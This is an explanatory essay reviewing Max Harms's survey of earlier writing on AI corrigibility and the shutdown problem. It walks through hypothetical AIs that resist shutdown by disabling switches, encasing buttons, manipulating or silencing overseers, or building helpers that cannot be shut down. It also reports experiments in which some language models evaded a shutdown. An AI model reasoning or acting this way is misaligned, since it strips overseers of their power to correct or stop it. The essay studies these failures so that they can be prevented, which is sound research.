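# Max Harms's review of earlier writing on corrigibility

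## What the review covers and the idea of corrigibility behind it

In AI safety research, corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. In stronger versions, the AI also helps them do so. A 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the term to the field, and many people have since tried to define more exactly what it requires of an AI. In June 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, published a long review of those attempts, "Existing Writing on Corrigibility". It is part 4 of a sequence of posts called "CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target", in which Harms proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only top-level goal. Harms therefore had a position to defend, and judged each text by how close it came to that position.

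### Why an agent would resist correction

Suppose an AI runs a parcel depot. Its designers gave it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Here the number is the count of parcels delivered by the end of the year, and the AI takes whichever action has the highest expected number. (When researchers write that such a system "wants" something, this is usually all they mean.) In March the owner notices that the AI is sending drivers out on icy roads, and there is an even chance that the owner will switch it off. If it stays on, it will deliver 10,000 parcels by the end of the year. If it is switched off now, the total will be 2,000. The expected total if the AI leaves the switch alone is therefore 6,000. Cutting the wire to the switch would take effort that reduces deliveries by perhaps 100, leaving 9,900, so the AI cuts the wire.

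Delivering parcels is this machine's terminal goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, and staying switched on matters only as a means to delivering parcels. The same reasoning applies if the owner wants to rewrite its utility function to count drivers' safety, because the AI would judge the change by its old function, and an AI with the new one would deliver fewer parcels. The owner is the principal, the person or group to whom an AI is meant to be corrigible. The term comes from the principal-agent problem in economics, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests and not their own.

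The AI would still cut the wire if its goal were almost anything other than parcels. Aims such as survival and gaining resources serve nearly every goal, so researchers call them instrumental drives. Harms calls them Omohundro Drives, after Stephen Omohundro, who described them in 2008. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), a later and much shorter statement of the CAST position, lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, acquiring resources and improving one's own thinking.

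"Almost any" leaves room for exceptions, and Harms's whole position depends on them. Part 1 of the sequence introduces Sleepy-Bot, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to switch itself off. However clever it becomes, it has little reason to take over the world, because switching itself off is easier. Harms does worry, in a footnote, that it might first build a helper to hunt down its other copies. Sleepy-Bot is also useless, so the challenge is to find a goal that opposes the instrumental drives but still lets the AI do useful work. *0. CAST*, the introduction to the sequence, names corrigibility as nearly the only such goal (Harms, 2024).

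### The review and its gaps

The review appeared on 10 June 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites that host much of the discussion of AI alignment. Harms works at MIRI, but *0. CAST* says the agenda is independent research and warns readers not to assume that other MIRI staff endorse it.

Most of the text is about the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Harms discusses the 2015 paper under Yudkowsky's name and apologizes to the co-authors Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. Shorter sections cover several posts by Alex Turner, a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, a shutdown mechanism designed by John Wentworth and David Lorell, and the writing of Steven Byrnes and Seth Herd. Thornley proposes making an AI safe to shut down by giving it incomplete preferences,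 so that for some pairs of options it would neither prefer one nor count them as equally good. The last section covers lists of desiderata, or desirable properties, that LessWrong users posted in 2022 after Yudkowsky asked for them. Harms answers only the lists that address the core idea and had more than ten points in the site's voting. Even so, Harms expected the result to be more detailed than 95 percent of readers would want.

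The review is detailed but leaves some work out. Harms had only just learned of "Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms", by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, and had not read it in depth. The review also doesn't respond to Armstrong's solo essays. The sequence's bibliography, in *0. CAST*, lists three of them from 2018, but Harms explained in the comments that they had not seemed central enough for a full reply. The bibliography also lists "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell about a robot that is unsure what a human prefers and must choose whether to let the human switch it off. The review never discusses it. This omission is the most likely to puzzle a newcomer, because the off-switch game is among the best-known mathematical treatments of the subject and comes from outside the MIRI circle.

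Harms writes in the introduction that, for most of a career in the field, corrigibility had looked like a grab-bag of properties that were pleasant in theory and perhaps incompatible with being an agent at all. Harms read the 2015 paper around the time it came out and was left with a confused idea of corrigibility and the belief that it was hard and maybe impossible. In 2023, a passage in Yudkowsky's serial novel *Project Lawful* led Harms to reconsider the question with new optimism. Harms expected the optimism to fade, as it usually does, but then found an essay by Christiano from about 2017 that said much the same thing and had a larger influence than the novel.

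Harms treats this kind of convergence as evidence that corrigibility is a real concept, reasoning that if separate people give matching accounts of how a corrigible agent would behave, something must explain the match. The argument has some force, since Harms had reached similar ideas before finding Christiano's essay. But the writers were not fully independent. Christiano's essay cites and answers Yudkowsky's pages on the subject, and Harms had read both the 2015 paper and the novel. Their agreement shows that people who know the same literature can share an intuition, which is weaker evidence than independent discovery would be. In part 1, Harms treats the question as testable and points to experiments on how far people's ideas of corrigible behaviour agree.

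### Harms's definition

Part 3a of the sequence gives the most careful definition, in which a corrigible agent "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws" in the agent. Harms includes flaws in how the agent is built, how it thinks and what it does, as well as in the results of its actions. The agent should take particular care to avoid causing problems the principal did not foresee.

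*Empowering* has a fairly exact meaning here. People have power over some part of the world when it turns out the way they want because they acted on their values. One can check by imagining the same people with different wishes and asking whether the world would have followed those instead. The depot owner has power over whether the AI runs if it turns off when the owner wants it off and stays on when the owner wants it on. Such power doesn't guarantee benefit, since a principal may use it foolishly or not at all. By this definition, an agent that overrides a bad decision for the principal's own good is no longer corrigible.

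An AI could pass that check and still cheat by making sure its owner never wants to switch it off. The word *freely* rules this out. Harms requires that nothing outside the principal manipulate the principal's values or restrict what the principal can think about. This excludes lies, as well as true statements chosen to lead someone to a false conclusion or distract them from something they would otherwise have considered. Harms ends up treating manipulation and disempowerment as the same thing, so even standing in someone's path counts as a mild case. In Part 3a, Harms raises but does not settle the question of whether an AI manipulates its principal if it provides only relevant facts but can predict exactly what the principal will decide on hearing them.

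A *flaw* is any feature of the world that someone judges worse than some alternative, and fixing it means improving that feature. In Harms's example, a man named Bob cleans a dirty carpet just as a world war breaks out far away. Bob has fixed the carpet even though the world as a whole has got worse. The definition is this local so that a change can count as a correction even if the principal hasn't foreseen all its effects. Fixing the consequences of an action means pushing the world back towards how it would have been had the agent done something else. Nobody can do this perfectly, but some actions are far easier to undo than others, and a corrigible agent has a reason to prefer the easier ones.

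*Robustly* means that all this should survive damage. Harms gives the example of a factory that makes spacecraft parts. Under sabotage, a robust factory goes on making good parts, perhaps more slowly, or it stops and tells everyone that it has stopped. A factory that ships defective parts is not robust. Harms attributes caution, straightforwardness and a preference for small-scale action to robustness, and even the ability to survive a cosmic ray that reverses the sign of the agent's utility function, but derives none of these. Harms acknowledges the gap between this English definition and anything one could compute, beginning with who counts as the principal and what counts as a consequence.

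### Three questions for every text

Harms's objections to other writers look scattered on a first reading. Most of them come down to three questions.

Harms treats corrigibility as a matter of what the agent values rather than what it believes, so part 3a drops a phrase from an earlier definition in which the agent reflects on itself as a flawed tool. Suppose the depot AI defers to the owner because it believes that the owner knows more about icy roads. If it reads ten years of accident records and stops believing this, it will also stop deferring. An AI that values the owner's being in control would keep deferring however much it learned about roads. Training can instil the wrong values, though, and Harms expects a first attempt to produce an agent that is only partly corrigible.

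Harms holds that corrigibility is a single property, from which the traits that writers list under it follow. Part 2 of the sequence tries to show this with stories about an AI called Cora. In one, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room and blows it out, because it can be relit but the burned wax can't be restored. She then tells her principal, in case there was a reason for the candle. Cora does this to keep her principal able to correct her, not because she has a separate rule about reversible actions. One reader found the stories appealing but saw only a set of helpful traits in them, not a single concept. Harms conceded much of this, saying that an AI trained on such examples would first memorise responses, then learn a hodgepodge of aims, which would merge into one only with luck.

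The question matters in practice because items on a list can conflict. In part 1, a spaceship's captain orders the ship's AI to deactivate while the AI has the life-support system in pieces. An AI with "shut down at once" among its top-level goals shuts down, and the crew may die. An AI that cares about the captain's power to correct it mentions the life support and offers to reassemble it first. This is a persuasive case for judgement over rules, but an uncomfortable one, because it relies on the AI's reasons being good when it may delay its own shutdown. Harms also wants a plain power switch, and wants the AI to understand that people must be free to use it.

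Corrigibility can be an AI's goal or a means to some other goal. If it is a means, it lasts only while it serves that other goal. Many proposals have the AI pursue what people prefer and accept correction because people prefer that too. Harms considers an AI that has learned human preferences slightly wrong and puts too much weight on happiness. The corrigible thing to do would be to report the error. But by the AI's mistaken measure, fixing the error would leave future people less happy, so it has a reason not to report it.

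CAST results from the answers "values", "one" and "the goal itself". The AI's only top-level aim is to be corrigible, and everything else reaches it as an instruction. If a company told such an AI to be helpful and harmless to customers, the AI would refuse a customer who asked for a bioweapon. But if its principal asked for one, it would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it. Harms thinks this kind of misuse is probably the plan's greatest weakness.

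Potham and Harms describe how the instrumental drives should change under this arrangement. The AI would preserve itself only as the principal's tool, and a shutdown command would override that immediately. It would help the principal revise its goals instead of guarding them, and it would acquire resources only as directed. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments, so someone would still have to build an AI that meets these specifications.

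Harms's hope of making AI corrigible rests on an attractor basin, a set of starting points from which people could, with the AI's help, make a nearly corrigible AI more corrigible. *0. CAST* also raises the worry that corrigibility is "anti-natural": as an AI learns to be competent, it also learns to protect itself, which makes it less corrigible. Harms did not claim to know which effect would be stronger, and thought the prudent course was for the world to stop building more capable AI until the science caught up. A later edit to the page reports that Harms's attempt at a mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically".

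### The nearest neighbours: Byrnes and Herd

Of everyone in the review, Byrnes and Herd stand closest to Harms, and the disagreements with them show how strict the CAST position is.

Byrnes argues that an AI whose preferences concern only the future state of the world cannot be corrigible. Such an AI could satisfy "humans will end up in control" by taking control now and handing it back in a century. "Humans will remain in control" rules this out because it concerns the whole course of events. Byrnes therefore sketches a paperclip-making AI that scores each plan both for paperclips and for how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the scores, for instance by a weighted average. Harms applauds the argument but objects to the average, because enough paperclips can make up for a loss of human control. With equal weights, a plan that scores 0.4 for paperclips and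 1.0 for control averages 0.7, and loses to one that scores 1.0 for paperclips and 0.5 for control, which averages 0.75. The objection is sound against a plain average, but Byrnes had left room for "something more complicated", and a rule that rejected every plan below some level of control would avoid this particular trade.

Herd proposes an AI whose primary goal is to do what its principal means by what the principal says. Harms considers this similar but not identical to corrigibility, and agrees with Herd's main point that shutdown is much easier to secure when following the principal is the central goal rather than an exception to another goal. Harms's reservation is about precision. Herd wants the AI to respect people's future instructions as well as their past ones, but future instructions depend on what the AI does in the meantime. Harms imagines that 99.9 percent of all the humans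 who will ever live predictably demand that the AI brainwash everyone into valuing brainwashing, which raises the question of whether the AI should obey them in advance. Herd had written that the goal was "not trivial to engineer" and that a very intelligent AI might settle on a definition of obedience nobody liked, so the two differ mainly in how much they fear a small error in the wording, which Harms thinks could be fatal.

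## The 2015 "Corrigibility" paper and agents that do not care about their off button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already run into the difficulty Herd describes, that shutdown is hard to secure as an exception to some other goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they tried to define such an exception mathematically, and no version they examined met all their conditions.

"Corrigibility" starts from four signs of a corrigible agent. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds new systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too. Harms accepts all four as necessary, though Yudkowsky later softened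 the third. Harms would have preferred the term "principal" to "the programmers", since owners or users could fill that role.

### The shutdown problem

"Corrigibility" then narrows the question to the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to control whether it is told. The problem is meant as a small model of correction to prove things about, not as a plan to fit real machines with a shutdown button.

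In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. The normal one (N here) is their first attempt at stating what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown one (S) rewards shutting down safely. They need to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
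2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises N.

The first condition is easy to meet, as Harms shows in part 3a with a paperclip maker. The AI scores one point per paperclip if nobody pushes the button, 100 if someone pushes it and the AI shuts down, and −100 if the AI stays on after a push or if the button is destroyed. This AI shuts down on command because 100 is higher than −100.

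The problem arises earlier. Suppose the AI can make 1,000,000 clips and there is a 50% chance that someone will push the button. Leaving the button alone is worth half of 1,000,000 plus half of 100, or 500,050. Encasing it in concrete reduces the total by only 10 clips, to 999,990, so the AI does that. The penalty for destroying the button doesn't apply, because the button is still there. If the AI can make only 40 clips, leaving the button alone is worth 70 and pushing it is worth 100, so the AI switches itself off.

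Replacing the button with a spoken order doesn't help because, as Harms points out, the AI would then have a reason to silence the people who might give the order, or to frighten them into giving it. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an agent has a reason to prevent a press if the reward for shutdown is too small, and to cause one if it is too large. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers would press it.

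### Making the agent indifferent

Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's that the paper adapts, sets the two cases equal. For each first action *a*, the combined utility is:

- N, if nobody presses the button
- S + f(*a*), if somebody does

where f(*a*) = E[N | no press; *a*] − E[S | press; *a*]

E[…] means the expected value. The correction f replaces the value the agent expects from shutting down with the value it would expect if nobody pressed the button. In the paperclip case, f is 1,000,000 − 100, or 999,900. A shutdown is now worth 1,000,000, the same as carrying on, so leaving the button alone is worth 1,000,000 whatever the chance of a press. Pouring the concrete is worth 999,990 in both cases, so the AI doesn't do it.

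The formula has a drawback, which Soares and colleagues point out themselves. They proved that until someone presses the button, such an agent behaves exactly like one that maximises N and is certain that nobody ever will. It therefore won't use any resources to keep its successors obedient. Suppose it is building machines, and making them respond to the button would mean producing one fewer clip. If it skips this and someone presses the button, the machines keep running and S may fall to minus a billion, but f rises by the same amount. The agent therefore makes the extra clip and leaves the machines unresponsive to the button.

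The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose N gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing for tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its score under the formula is 10 however the coin falls. It therefore builds the arm. The same reasoning could lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best.

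"Corrigibility" also admits that its authors couldn't define S. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of the heavy machinery at once, and taking everything down safely could take days, during which part of the agent would have to stay on. The paper leaves the shutdown problem "wide-open".

### What Harms adds to these objections

Harms argues in part 3a that utility indifference is a dead end. Some of his argument repeats the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", which had already raised the objection that successors need not inherit the design.

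Harms also objects that the approach requires the agent to be an explicit score maximiser that can work out what it would have scored if no one had pressed the button. This assumption was reasonable for the symbolic AI that the authors had in mind, but a trained neural network usually contains no utility function to which anyone could add f.

Harms also worries about the imagined case in which nobody presses the button. Suppose the AI considers threatening a man with a gun, and he would certainly press the button in response. Asking what happens if he doesn't press it assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows, including unlimited paperclips. But the 2015 formula averages over the cases in which no press occurs, which involves no counterfactual of this kind. The average is undefined if an action makes a press certain. Soares and colleagues suggested counterfactual reasoning only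 as a possible fix for the coin problem, so Harms's objection applies to a repair that they had left for future work. Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 design does use counterfactuals. Its two sub-agents, one assuming that the button will be pressed and the other that it won't, must agree on every action. Harms replies in the review that the sub-agents might agree to build a successor that suspends the original AI and fills the universe with paperclips.

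The most serious objection in part 3a is that indifference to the button is compatible with almost any other harm. People can obstruct a paperclip maker without going near its button. If the agent had a bioweapon that could kill everyone, it would probably use it, and until then it would manipulate people into trusting it. This follows from the proof in "Corrigibility" that the agent acts like an ordinary maximiser of N. Harms concedes in a footnote that "Corrigibility" never claimed to offer more.

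Harms adds that an indifferent AI wouldn't repair a broken stop button. This is true under the 2015 formula, which gives the agent no reason to spend even one clip on changing the chance of a press. It is doubtful under the scores in part 3a, where the indifferent AI still scores −100 if the button is destroyed, however many clips it has made. If the score is counted at the end, an AI that found its button in pieces would give up nearly all of its million clips to rebuild it. The AI would lack a reason to rebuild it only if even brief destruction made the penalty permanent, and Harms doesn't specify when the score is counted. The AI wouldn't repair a button that had only jammed, since the list has no penalty for that.

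### "A bit of a misstep"

Harms praises the paper as pioneering but in hindsight considers it "a bit of a misstep". Harms thinks the toy model distracted people, and that doing formal work on corrigibility before anyone had a deep intuitive grasp of it probably stifled the idea. Harms mainly objects that N and S describe how the world should turn out, while corrigibility is about the relationship between an agent and its principal.

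This describes the paper's examples fairly, but not its mathematics. Utility in the model depends on the agent's first action, what it then observes and its second action, which are the entire history of a very short game. S can even penalise a first action that creates a successor nobody can shut down. A function of this kind could also reward an agent for having dealt honestly with its programmers. Harms himself says elsewhere in the review that an outcome can include facts about how it came about, and that an agent with preferences over such histories still counts as maximising expected utility.

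Part 3a gives a further reason for the verdict. For people to control whether an AI shuts down, the AI has to tell them what they need to know and keep the controls working. Flaws in its thinking could interfere with either, so it must also welcome repair. If the parts of corrigibility depend on each other, working on them one at a time is like building an animal organ by organ, and we learn little about whole animals from seeing that every half-built one is dead. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who takes the failures of 2015 as proof that corrigibility is impossible. But it is no evidence that all the parts would work together, and it makes Harms's view harder to test, because failures of individual parts no longer count against it.

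In part 3a, Harms sketches his own scheme, which directly scores the AI's relationship with its principal. The AI gets 50 points if the principal exists and can give commands that reflect the principal's preferences, 100 for following those commands, including a command to shut down, and −200 for manipulating the principal, which includes disabling or killing them. If the principal has asked for paperclips, an honest AI that makes them scores 150, while one that kills the principal and makes them anyway scores −100. An AI that ignores an order to shut down but does nothing worse scores 50.

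The list depends on the word "manipulate", which Harms doesn't define. Harms calls the list too coarse to be a real proposal and doubts that the term is easy to define. In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues also warned against this approach. They argued that a penalty for deception only sends the agent looking for ways to influence people that the definition misses, and compared it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Harms agrees with that passage in the review.

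The list gives Harms's AI a separate goal for the penalty to restrain, though a defender might say it has none. If the paperclip order has only an even chance of success, the AI expects 100 points. If it could get the principal to ask for something certain to succeed, such as a shutdown, it would expect 150. It therefore gains 50 points by nudging the principal towards easy requests, and nothing stops it except its own idea of what counts as manipulation.

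### Incomplete preferences

Indifference is also fragile. If the depot AI values a full year's work and a shutdown in March exactly equally, one extra parcel in the full year gives it a reason to guard the switch. In 2024, Thornley proved that under some innocent-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button. Harms would drop this condition by training the AI to mind. Thornley thinks such training might miss kinds of tampering that nobody had thought of, and instead drops the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

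Thornley explains incomplete preferences with ice cream. You might choose at random between pistachio and either plain mint or mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of utilities can describe this, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint. Thornley wants an AI to treat the length of its own life this way. It would prefer some lives to others of the same length, but have no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either was.

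Such an agent has no reason to pay for a longer life, just as you wouldn't bribe the ice cream seller to get one of two flavours between which you had no preference. Thornley's 2025 paper has an example with an AI that cares only about paperclips:

| | Clips if shutdown comes early | Clips if it comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
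| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent only compares outcomes in which shutdown happens at the same time, whether early or late. In each comparison, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, so the agent allows it. The argument requires that resisting uses up some resources, which Thornley thinks it nearly always does.

Harms reviewed an earlier version of the proposal and doubted that incomplete preferences were needed. Wentworth had argued that no complete set of preferences could describe an agent that pays to get more money but never pays to affect its off button. Harms gave a set of complete preferences that does. The agent ends up with $1, with $2 or switched off, and a plus sign means that it has spent nothing to influence the result. Harms assigns utilities of 0 to OFF, 99 to OFF+, 1 to $1, 1.5 to $1+, 2 to $2 and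 2.5 to $2+. The agent will pay to move from $1+ to $2 because that raises its utility from 1.5 to 2. It won't pay to switch itself off, which would lower its utility from 1.5 to 0, or to stay on, which would lower it from 99 to 2.

The numbers barely work, and Harms admits that changing $2 to $1,000 breaks them unless OFF+ rises too. The agent also isn't neutral about shutdown. It would always switch itself off if it could do so for free, since 99 is greater than 2.5.

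Thornley stops agents with incomplete preferences from making foolish trades by adding a rule that an agent never picks anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Harms called this a bait-and-switch, because a rule for choosing is itself a preference. If the description of each outcome includes the options the agent gave up, the agent's preferences become complete again, but they are now preferences about histories.

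### The exchange with Thornley

Thornley replied in the LessWrong comments that anyone can make an agent look like a utility maximiser by redescribing what its preferences are about, and that this doesn't affect the proposal. The important question is which preferences people can train. The AI in Harms's example, which spends resources on its goals except when the spending would resist shutdown, might be hard to produce.

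Thornley also corrected two errors in the review, and Harms conceded both. Harms had treated the independence axiom of utility theory as a rule about unused alternatives, but it concerns gambles that share a component. Harms had also claimed that a trader can easily drain money from any agent with intransitive preferences. This is true if the preferences run in a circle, but in other cases it is true only if the preferences are complete.

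Harms later wrote in summary that one can describe Thornley's agent as a special kind of utility maximiser, "but so what?" The important thing, he said, is that people can set it up so that it provably won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. Thornley called this a good summary, adding only that choices do predict behaviour once one specifies what the preferences are about. This agreement resolves most of the review's philosophical objection.

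Harms's practical objections hold up better. He imagines a paperclip maker that wants a helper. Writing a shutdownable helper would take 99,000 keystrokes and writing an ordinary maximiser 55,000, so it writes the maximiser, and by the time anyone notices, the stop button is useless. Thornley replied that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, and that people could instruct it to build only shutdownable helpers. Harms asked why one shouldn't train for corrigibility directly if training can produce that kind of obedience. Thornley granted that this was an advantage of truly corrigible agents, but doubted that CAST would produce them with high probability, and preferred to secure shutdown first. The 2025 paper gives a better answer to the keystroke example, which is that the easiest helper for an AI to make is a copy of itself, and the copy would be shutdownable too.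 That works only if the AI can access its own parameters.

Thornley and Harms didn't settle the question of manipulation. Thornley argued that subtle manipulation takes more resources than the crude kind, so the agent would manipulate people crudely and they would notice. Harms replied that a person trying to gain control of a company is usually subtle and patient, even with no fear of being killed. This seems right, since secrecy is useful for more than staying switched on.

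Harms and Thornley came closest to agreeing on how much assurance to ask for. Harms hopes that a shallow aversion to tampering would hold long enough for people to strengthen it. Thornley thought this pretty likely, but doubted that it could make anyone more than 95 percent sure of being able to shut an AI down. Harms agreed that something nearer to a proof would be better.

### Thornley's later work

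In 2025 Thornley renamed the idea POST-agency, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. People train such an agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. The trained agents varied the length almost perfectly at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length they got. Thorstad objects that this way of counting leaves out a loss. If a game lasts two steps, or five with the button, an ordinary agent presses the button whenever the longer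 game has more coins. The neutral agent still picks at random, even if the longer game has a thousand times as many. The proposal requires this loss, because an agent that kept itself running longer whenever that earned it more coins would have a reason to resist shutdown.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely AIs are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad finds the evidence thin. In the most thorough study he examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 nearly did, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions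 explained how to comply. These tests are weak evidence about an AI with a strong reason to stay on, because nothing serious was at stake in them.

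## Yudkowsky and Christiano on where corrigibility comes from

The work on off buttons addressed one piece of corrigibility at a time. Yudkowsky also wondered whether all the pieces might follow from a single principle, simple enough for an AI to learn. He called the search for it the hard problem of corrigibility. Christiano also suspects there is a simple core, but expects an AI to pick it up while learning what people want. Harms agrees with both about the core but not about how an AI would come to have it.

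### The hard problem

Yudkowsky described the problem of corrigibility on Arbital, a site of explanatory pages. His ideal AI looks at itself as its programmers do. If its calculations give some drastic action an enormous value, it suspects a design error and asks the programmers before acting. It doesn't try to bypass them by working out what they would correct and making the change itself, or by taking their brains apart to find out. Yudkowsky thought the principle might be much simpler than human values, because it would be the same if aliens were building the AI.

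Harms writes that this possibility gives him hope. But Yudkowsky's AI defers because it believes that it is unfinished and that its programmers know better, and Harms points out that those beliefs may be false. An AI that sees itself as helping its programmers fix design errors could also decide that they are now making errors, and stop them to protect their earlier work.

Yudkowsky had seen part of this danger. He wanted the AI to have a kind of doubt that differs from ordinary uncertainty, because an AI could resolve ordinary uncertainty by gathering evidence and then ignore the programmers, but he couldn't define it. Harms doesn't rely on this doubt. His AI assigns its highest utility to consulting the principal, and treats the utility calculation as the output of a useful scoring program that may be wrong. This avoids the need to define a special kind of doubt, but someone still has to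 make the AI value consulting the principal.

Yudkowsky also asks less of the AI than Harms does. On Arbital, he does not include rebuilding a broken shutdown button in the basic requirements, because people might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own correction. Harms calls passivity a dead end and suspects this is the source of their disagreement.

### An AI that does not think about minds

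Harms traces the passivity to an item on a list in the novel *Project Lawful*. The list gives sixteen requirements for an AI that people have to build in a hurry for one limited job. An AI that meets them has a task with limits on time and effort, stops at the first adequate solution, and thinks in concepts its operators can follow. Yudkowsky's running example of what can go wrong is an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop.

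Harms likes much of the list but expects a corrigible AI to show most of these traits without separate rules. Some of the rules also seem too rigid to him. An AI ordered to guard a tomb indefinitely, for example, doesn't need a time limit. Yudkowsky wants one part of the system to find solutions and a separate part to check whether they are safe. Harms imagines a car designer that ignores the wider world and puts a scheming AI into every car. The safety checker approves the car because it can't see the designer's reasoning, while a single system could have noticed the problem.

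The most important item here is "behaviorism", the requirement that the AI not model other minds. Yudkowsky worries that an AI might come to suspect that hostile aliens have it in a box and will punish it unless it influences its operators in some way. An AI that never thinks about minds can't be manipulated this way. Harms agrees that modelling an enemy in detail gives the enemy power over one's thoughts, but considers a complete ban an extreme overreaction. Harms concludes that a behaviorist AI probably couldn't be corrigible, because a corrigible AI must tell its principal apart from the rest of the world and distinguish an order to shut down from a remark such as "when I say 'shut down' you need to turn off".

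Yudkowsky's ban may be narrower than Harms takes it to be. Another item on the list mentions the AI's "(hopefully behavioristic) operator models", so Yudkowsky expected the AI to have some model of what its operators do. That might be enough for a machine that stops when someone flips a switch, but it isn't enough for corrigibility as Harms defines it. An AI that must leave people free to correct it has to know whether it has misled them, which requires knowing something about what they believe. But that knowledge would also make the AI good at manipulation if its training went wrong.

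The last item on the list is the hard problem of corrigibility. Yudkowsky advises people in a hurry not to attempt it because it is too deep and too difficult to pin down. Harms thinks people are in a hurry and should attempt it anyway, because one simple idea seems easier to teach than an ability to work with people without thinking about their minds.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano's essay is about what he calls act-based agents, which act on what their overseer wants in the short term. He calls an agent benign if it acts in accordance with our preferences. People want to be able to switch their machines off and don't want machines to lie to them, so a benign act-based agent lets them switch it off and doesn't lie. If they find it less corrigible than they would like, it has made an ordinary error in predicting their preferences. The design doesn't need carefully balanced utilities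 like those in the 2015 paper.

Christiano gives reasons to expect few such errors. Even an AI that knows very little about people can predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine off. Judging whether a plan would mislead someone is also easier than inventing a subtle deception, so an AI able to deceive should be able to recognise deception. An AI's predictions also improve as it gets smarter, so people would see whether the approach works long before the AI became dangerous.

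The short term is important to Christiano's argument. He agrees that correction is fragile if an AI shares our long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them, because even a slight difference in values would turn it against its overseer. In one version of his proposal, the AI rates each action by how happy the overseer would be with it. Its rating for seizing a power station would depend on what the overseer would think of the seizure, with no credit for what the AI could later do with the electricity. This removes much of the usual reason to gather resources. Harms writes that he fails to see what difference the short term makes, so he doesn't answer this part of the argument.

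His other objections are stronger. Someone who asks a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee and has few wishes about corrigibility. The same person would rather have a cure for cancer, so a robot that could produce one would ignore the order and do that. Most people would be delighted, but the robot has acted on its own estimate of what would delight them, which may be wrong. Early AIs would probably learn stand-ins for people's preferences, such as spoken approval or a pleased expression. Suppose such an AI would lose five points for disobedience if it refused to shut down, but would gain eight points' worth of smiles by staying on. It would refuse, even though it correctly predicted that the overseer would object.

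Harms also asks what happens when people don't want to be kept informed, for example on a battlefield. Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky's 2022 request for lists runs into the same difficulty. He imagined an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. The owner would like it to confess. A clumsy cover-up would fail and earn a bad rating, but an identical vase and elaborate lies would earn the best rating. High ratings therefore come from honesty or complete deception, separated by a gap of partial deception that is rated badly. Christiano identified corrigibility with the honest side, but he didn't think the gap would reliably keep an AI there. Harms points out that there may be no gap if the owner doesn't care to hear about vases. The AI should then replace the vase without comment, which is only slightly different from also subtly persuading the owner that the AI is doing a good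 job.

Harms offers a charitable reading of Christiano, in which training makes the agent so narrow that it never considers most of what it could do. But on that reading, somebody has trained it for something close to corrigibility. This diagnosis seems right, because calling the agent "benign" assumes that training has already succeeded, and an argument about an agent that has learned our preferences can't show what a partly trained one would do.

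### The basin

Christiano also claims that corrigibility has a broad attractor basin. Most agents would build successors that share their preferences, including any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent would want its successor to have the overseer's preferences. It may understand these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want errors in its understanding corrected, so the errors should shrink from one version to the next. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

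Harms says this picture strongly influenced his thinking, but he objects to the word "broad" because a basin can be steep without being large. Steepness is how strongly a nearly corrigible AI moves towards full corrigibility, and size is how many possible minds are near enough to be drawn in. A steep but tiny basin would be little help, since the first round of training has to land inside it. Harms expects a large basin because he thinks corrigibility is a simple idea.

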